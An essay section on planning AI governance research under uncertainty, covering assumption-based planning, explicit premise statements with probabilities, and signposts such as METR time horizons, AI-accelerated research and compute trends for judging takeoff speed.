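The first step is often the hardest because planners do not write down everything they assume. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, but the planners had stated only 15. They list nine as examples and judged only the unstated ones arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. To find such assumptions, they suggest looking for choices in the plan and asking what would make each the right one. An army that stresses attack over defence must be assuming something about the wars it will fight. Similarly, a governance agenda made up entirely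 of five-year projects assumes at least five years are left.

For the second step, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep and had to guess the Army's missions. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed what the experts thought might have changed. One was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which cast doubt on the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in global stability. An AI governance team could try the same exercise, in which a researcher who woke up in 2036 might ask whether AI companies still employed human researchers, or whether China made the best chips.

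Dewar warns in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the method is no use for planning from scratch, so researchers can use it to test a draft agenda but not to choose the questions. Most of the evidence that it works comes from its developers. Dewar reports that it typically reveals at least one or two important assumptions that planners had missed. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans assumed continued economic growth, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn.

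### What a premise statement should contain

A good premise statement includes the premise itself, with a threshold and a date, because nobody can check whether "AI will arrive soon" has failed. It also includes an observation that would count against the premise because it is more likely if the premise is false, and a list of the questions that would still be worth answering if the premise failed. These parts follow directly from assumption-based planning.

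The fourth part, the author's probability, does not. Dewar's method requires judging only whether an assumption could plausibly fail, which is enough for deciding what to monitor. A funder choosing between agendas also needs to know how likely it is to fail. Suppose an agenda is worth 10 units if its premise holds and 3 if it fails, and the funder could instead support something worth 5 either way. The agenda is the better choice if its premise has more than about a 29% chance of holding. If the author puts that chance at 40% and the funder puts it at 15%, both can see why they disagree about the grant.

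The last part is a review date, since a warning sign is useless if nobody looks for it.

Doing all this for every assumption would take too long. Eisinger and colleagues argue that in risk assessments, assigning a probability to each assumption quickly becomes infeasible and tends to introduce new assumptions. They extracted 23 assumptions from a published study of flood risk in Bergen, Norway. They rated ten as low risk and did nothing more about those. They gave each of the seven medium-risk assumptions at least a signpost, and each of the six high-risk ones a signpost and at least one further action. An agenda could similarly reserve full premise statements for the two or three assumptions that matter most.

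One of the questions in Barnett and Scher's agenda is "What is a suitable emergency response plan, for both AI projects and governments?" They admit that many of their questions still need narrowing before anyone can start work. Suppose a team of lawyers takes this one up in January 2027 and expects to finish by the end of September. For the plan to be useful, the emergency has to come after they finish and move too fast for officials to improvise. Officials also have to hear about it in time, and some law has to allow them to act. The team could rewrite the question as follows, with invented probabilities:

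| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | Which existing laws would let the US government order a company, within a week, to stop using a new model for AI research? |
| Premise | A US company fully automates AI research between October 2027 and December 2030, and AI far beyond human ability follows within a year. "Fully automates" means that research would continue at nearly the same pace if every human researcher left. |
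| Probability | 50% that automation happens between those dates, and 40% that takeoff is this fast if it does, so 20% for the whole premise |
| What survives if automation comes earlier (15%) | A two-page list of the most promising laws, which the team will publish in March 2027 |
| What survives if automation comes later (35%) or takeoff is slower (30%) | The legal analysis, but not the one-week timetable or the list of company contacts |
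| What would count against it | On the date: outside testers find that AI sped up research at the leading companies no more in September 2027 than in January. On takeoff: six months after a company automates its research, its models are improving no faster than before. |
| Review | 1 October 2027, or within two weeks of a company announcing full automation |

The new question is much narrower. It leaves out what the companies themselves should do, so another team would have to cover that. But a reader can now tell what the lawyers will produce and when it would stop being useful.

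The statement can also change how the lawyers spend their time. Suppose the finished work is worth 10 units if the premise holds, 2 if automation comes early, and 4 if it comes late or takeoff is slow. The expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.65 × 4 = 4.9. More than half of that, 2.6 units, comes from the late or slow cases. The lawyers should therefore make the general legal analysis thorough and put company-specific details in a separate chapter that others can replace. In Dewar's terms, this is a hedging action. They could also take a shaping action by pressing for a rule requiring companies to tell officials when they automate their research.

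Someone who, like Lifland and colleagues, expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would put the probability of early automation much higher than 15%, and might ask the lawyers to publish the two-page list in January and finish the rest later. If the agenda hadn't stated its probability, this disagreement might never have come up.

### Reasons to leave premises out

People may quote a stated probability as a prediction. A journalist could write a headline saying the lawyers predict superintelligence by 2031, and the team might lose credibility if it didn't arrive by then. The lawyers can make this harder by putting the more likely outcome first: "We think there is an 80% chance that this premise is false." They could also give the probability above which the work is worth doing, like the 29% in the funder's example, so that readers can compare it with their own forecasts. But this threshold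 depends on rough estimates of the payoffs, and funders will still want to know how likely the lawyers think the premise is, so it is probably best to give both figures.

Explicit premises can also divide people who would otherwise support the same policy. In the web preview of their essay, Winter and Bullock argue that optimists and pessimists about AI should agree on building government capacity, whatever they would later do with it. If the essay had opened by forecasting a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030, some readers would have argued about the number and ignored the policy. Policymakers who think such forecasts are science fiction might have stopped reading. Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorized agreements, which work because people don't have to agree on their reasons for supporting a policy.

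Barnett and Scher handle their premises fairly well. They argue that the ability to halt AI development would also help against terrorism and other security threats, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control still have a reason to support it. They state their more disputed premises in the appendix.

An organisation can also keep sensitive premises private. The Army's plan assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, which its planners could hardly debate in public. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether an organisation should suppress such assumptions, but they recommend reviewing them occasionally, in private if necessary. Keeping premises private may suit an army, but it is riskier for a coalition, whose members could feel misled if they discovered that their partners had hidden one. A public appendix avoids that risk and still keeps the forecast out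 of the first paragraph of a minister's briefing.

Stating premises can help a coalition too. Narayanan and colleagues point out that an apparent disagreement may turn out to be a question people can investigate. Three of the five proposals they studied assume that companies can prevent the theft of their models, and the other two do not mention it. Their proponents may think theft is unimportant, or that it matters but nobody will solve it for a long time. In the second case, evidence about how quickly security is improving could bring the groups closer. Apparent agreement can also be misleading. The academics and the Californian legislators both wanted to prevent catastrophes, but only the academics proposed licences.

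Conditional advice is harder to use. Five premises that can each be true or false produce 32 combinations, and no minister will read 32 recommendations, which is another reason to keep to two or three premises. The minister needs only one recommendation and its main exception, such as "Prepare the order now, but drop the one-week timetable if progress has not sped up six months after a company automates its research." The full statement is for funders and other researchers. Officials may still remember the recommendation and forget the exception, so the authors should send a reminder after each review.

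A list of premises can also give false confidence if the most important one is missing. Outsiders can help find missing premises, as they did with OpenAI's strategy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two authors with no connection to the company's leadership, tries to reconstruct the full case using four claims, including that slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. It ends with six points on which the conclusion depends, such as how hard alignment is and whether today's leading companies are more cautious than future ones would be. A commenter then objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

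To invite such objections, Dewar suggests presenting the list as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. Newcomers will often add something that seems obvious, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions were found this way.

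## What would show which scenario is unfolding?

A researcher who has written down a premise needs to know what evidence to watch for. Dewar's method attaches a *signpost* to each vulnerable assumption in a plan, and the same idea works for timelines and takeoff. A signpost is an observation that is more likely in one scenario than in another. Researchers need to choose signposts in advance because someone with a firm view can read almost any news about AI as confirmation.

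### What makes a signpost informative

Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that takeoff will be fast. It picks a signpost that it has an 80% chance of seeing within a year if takeoff is going to be fast and a 40% chance of seeing if takeoff is going to be slow. If the team sees it, the probability of a fast takeoff becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

If the year passes without it, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.48, or 12.5%.

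The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, here 0.8 to 0.4, not on how impressive the event is. If record chip sales have a 95% chance of happening before a fast takeoff and a 90% chance before a slow one, seeing them raises the team's estimate of a fast takeoff only from 30% to 31%. A signpost with chances of 80% and 10% would raise it to 77%.

In the earlier choice between an emergency plan (F), a study of courts and regulators (S) and training for government testers (R), S has the highest expected value at a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and F has the highest at 46%. The first signpost would therefore change the team's choice, but record chip sales would not. A team that has to choose now would pick S and expect 5.6 units of good, compared with about 6.0 if it could see the signpost first without losing anything by waiting. That gain disappears if the signpost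 comes after the team has committed its time, so a good signpost also has to appear early. A company's announcement that it has built superintelligence would be very strong evidence but would come far too late for most planning.

A signpost should also be hard to game. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The version of a model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

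Two signposts, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would together raise a scenario's probability from 30% to 63%, but only if they were independent. Scores on two coding tests usually rise together, so the second test adds little evidence.

### Canaries and indicators

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed an early method for finding signposts in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). The organisers choose an event they want warning of, such as AI that matches people at most tasks, and ask experts which milestones would come before it. Together, the experts then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another if reaching the first helps with the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, or warning sign, because progress towards several other milestones may follow it. One candidate was flexible memory, roughly the ability to store knowledge and reuse it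 in new situations.

The map lets outsiders see and challenge the experts' reasoning, and Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the public to use such warnings to influence the technology. But there is no set threshold for "flexible memory", so two people could easily disagree about whether today's models have it. The method is also better at finding what comes before advanced AI than at distinguishing a fast takeoff from a slow one, because any ability necessary for advanced AI will appear before both.

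RAND's April 2026 review gives a more practical list, which links each indicator to one of the disputes behind the forecasts.

| Domain | What to watch | What it bears on | Status in the April review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Tests that a model cannot pass by memorising | Whether current methods are enough for AGI | Well below experts on the hardest tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
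| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Takeoff speed | AI boosts productivity, but people direct strategy and form new hypotheses |
| Economic use | Productivity, adoption beyond pilot projects, national statistics | Diffusion | Some workers gain, but national statistics show no effect yet |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether bigger ones still bring gains | Whether scaling keeps working | Leading runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
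| Security-related abilities | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomous operation | When security measures become urgent | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

The status entries went out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Another chapter of the same review already reported scores of roughly 85% and 70% for two models in February. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

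The entry on security is out of date too, at least for hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The models faced no active defenders and had some extra access at the start because of a setup error. The entry on AI research now understates how much AI contributes, though people still seem to set the strategy.

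The list of things to watch has held up much better than the status entries, so an agenda that borrows from the list should date every reading.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *P*, to the time *t* that a task takes a person:

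*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The parameter *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 6 hours 45 minutes.

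METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. It finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a forecast made in January put the longest horizon at the end of the year at 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low.

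The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours.

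Equal growth in an AI's time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

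Time horizons inferred from real work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests. Naam's ratios for September imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at an 80% success rate, while extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. He discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

A warning can come years earlier or later depending on the measure used. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising assumptions about long timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. If two weeks of work is 80 hours, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches that length in about six months, around May 2027. A 12-minute horizon growing at the same rate takes more than two and a half years. Part of this difference comes from Naam's stricter standard of 80% reliability.

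Time horizons are mainly evidence about timelines and about whether current methods are enough. A long plateau would support the view that those methods will hit a limit. Time horizons are much less useful for telling a fast takeoff from a slow one, because both sides would expect steady doubling until AI does most AI research. A doubling time that kept getting shorter would favour a fast takeoff. In April, Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time at four months. It has since fallen to 3.6 months, but that is weak evidence because ErnestScribbler produced changes about as large by varying the analysis.

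### AI doing AI research

The most useful indicators of takeoff speed concern the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Davidson divides this loop into three steps and judges what METR's findings at Anthropic imply for each.

1. **Better models supply more research labour.** This step is much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour.
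2. **More labour increases total research effort.** A roughly twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of compute for experiments rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later.
3. **More effort produces better models.** This step also looks somewhat stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

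METR measured the loop as a whole, mainly with Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimated accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

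People who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to speed up research, so a doubled pace does not by itself settle the takeoff dispute. The two sides disagree about what happens next. If Anthropic's pace doubled again by the middle of 2027 without faster growth in compute, a fast takeoff would look considerably more likely. If it stayed at about twice the old rate while models kept getting better, bottlenecks would look more important.

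Measuring acceleration requires a trustworthy scale, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has one. A one-degree rise in Celsius is the same size at any temperature, but a one-point gain on an AI benchmark may be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. A graph can therefore bend upwards because of the scale's design. This is a good reason to distrust claims of acceleration that rest on a single index.

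Experiments that count hours avoid part of the problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task, but anyone could repeat it with each new model to see whether the time savings were growing.

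Researchers also need judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this by having a model design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and draw conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

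METR's results on its own judgement tasks point the other way. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may differ because an experiment on a model produces a number, while experienced researchers have to judge whether a new evaluation is worthwhile. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, similarly found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

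If AI can speed up only the checkable parts of research, the rest may become a bottleneck. A clear improvement on METR's evaluation-design task would therefore be a better sign of a fast takeoff than another record in coding. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Compute, prices and use in the economy

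Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip sales bear on whether companies can keep scaling up, but rapid growth fits either kind of takeoff. A software-driven intelligence explosion could also start without any increase in sales.

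Compute figures are more useful for ruling out other explanations. If models improve faster but compute doesn't grow any faster, better software must account for the difference. METR reasoned this way at Anthropic, where it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Ruiloba Portilla's figure for one set of benchmarks was 73-fold, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. Falling prices remove one obstacle to diffusion, but they are weak evidence about others, such as regulation, liability and the time it takes to reorganise a hospital.

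*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent did this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is a large change in about a year, but the index doesn't measure whether anyone hires AI to do this work.

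Succeeding at separate projects is also different from doing a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Employment figures measure diffusion more directly, though economists disagree about the cause of any change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure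 to AI.

These studies matter to people who work on unemployment insurance or medical liability, but they are nearly useless for detecting a fast takeoff, which might begin inside one company while national figures hardly changed. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 and someone who expects decades of slow progress could predict the same employment statistics for early 2027.

### What observers can miss

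AI companies hold the best evidence about takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration much clearer. METR saw more evidence than it could publish, but says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all would not have ended the argument.

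Sarma and colleagues want companies to agree on standard measures of how far AI has automated their research, in a format they could share with outsiders. A company acting alone may worry about regulators, rivals and its reputation, so the researchers suggest an industry-wide commitment or an agreement that a government helps arrange. Naam wants Anthropic to publish internal data, as OpenAI has done and Google has begun to do. Useful measures might include how many experiments AI systems choose without a person's approval, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the code that AI writes. Existing reporting laws require little of this.

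Public tests have a different problem. They stop working when models get too good. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Leading models' scores then bunched so closely that the test could barely separate them. METR's older tasks were nearly too easy for Opus 4.6, and the uncertainty around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Replacing such a test gets more expensive as models improve. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks requires paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

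Some signals also arrive too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Economic growth is an especially late signal, because under Christiano's definition nobody can confirm that a takeoff was slow until the economy has doubled over four years.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips that the industry then adopted as a target. Predictions of imminent AGI may attract money and talent that bring it closer. A warning can prevent the event it describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive cites faster AI progress since roughly the summer as one of two reasons for companies to slow down. If they did slow down and takeoff took years, a signpost that had pointed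 to a fast takeoff would look mistaken, even if takeoff would have been fast without the slowdown.

Many forecasters rely on the same evidence, which limits how much their opinions can show about which scenario is unfolding. Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Ten forecasters who revise their dates after reading one report are much weaker evidence than ten who reach the same conclusion from different data.

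### Trip wires and advance commitments

Sarma and colleagues advise against *trip wires*, which are signposts that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their significance once AI has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The researchers do want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, but they would use these to start a discussion, not to decide its outcome.

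Mengesha makes the opposite case. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players who did not know the threshold for disaster stopped investing enough to avoid disaster, even when they wanted to cooperate. AI companies and governments may do the same if each is unsure what the others would do. Published commitments reduce that uncertainty. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that organisations post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. Mengesha accepts that when triggers are badly set, false alarms damage credibility and missed alarms let harm build up.

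Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when capability improves twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less definite in a confidential version, where it said it was plausible that the factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

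In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

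People did dispute the threshold at the time, as Sarma and colleagues would expect. But without a published threshold, outsiders would have had no number to check the company's statement against. The dispute is a reason to define the measure precisely and have someone outside the company do the measuring. The lack of policy change after earlier milestones is also not strong evidence against trip wires, since governments had mostly not committed to act when AI reached those milestones.

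How automatic a response should be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A research group can hold an extra meeting whenever a signpost appears, even if nine out of ten meetings change nothing. A company could commit to notify a regulator within days. An order to stop training a model could cost billions of dollars, so officials would reasonably want to look at the circumstances first, but they can still commit in advance to a deadline for deciding.

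### Tying an agenda to a few signposts

The AI Futures Project shows how regular reviews can work. In April it planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and it listed the reasons for each change. Some reasons were new data, including results for three new models and a shorter estimate of METR's doubling time. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, changed his interpretation of what an automated coder would need, cutting the required time horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one. Because the group listed its reasons separately, a reader who accepts the new data can still reject the new interpretation.

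A governance group could do this with three signposts. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% and writes down the following estimates (all invented) of what it will see by the end of June 2027.

| Signpost | Chance if takeoff will be fast | Chance if takeoff will be slow | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors find a leading company improving its models at least 1.5 times as fast as in October 2026, without faster growth in compute | 60% | 20% | Takeoff speed |
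| METR's staff judge at least a quarter of AI-designed evaluations useful | 70% | 35% | Takeoff speed |
| A model meets Epoch AI's employee standard on real work tasks | 60% | 50% | Diffusion |

If the first two signposts are independent, seeing both raises the group's estimate to 72%, and seeing neither lowers it to 9%. Seeing only the second leaves it at 30%, because the two results cancel out. The first two are probably related, so the group should change its estimate somewhat less than these figures. The third signpost hardly affects the estimate, but it could change the plans of a colleague who studies employment law.

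The group should decide beforehand what each result would change. At 72% it might move most of its staff to an emergency plan, at 9% it might start a five-year study, and at 30% it would carry on as before. Deciding this in advance makes it easier to keep the agenda unchanged after an impressive product launch that was equally likely in either scenario.

One person should be responsible for collecting the readings each quarter. A fast takeoff could begin and end between quarterly meetings, so the group also needs a rule for calling an early review, for instance within two weeks of a company announcing that it has fully automated its research. When a test becomes too easy, the group should choose a replacement before looking at the latest models' scores on the new test.

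If no company lets outside assessors in by the end of June, the group should record the first signpost as unknown rather than unseen, because a company in the middle of a fast takeoff may have more reason than usual to keep outsiders away.
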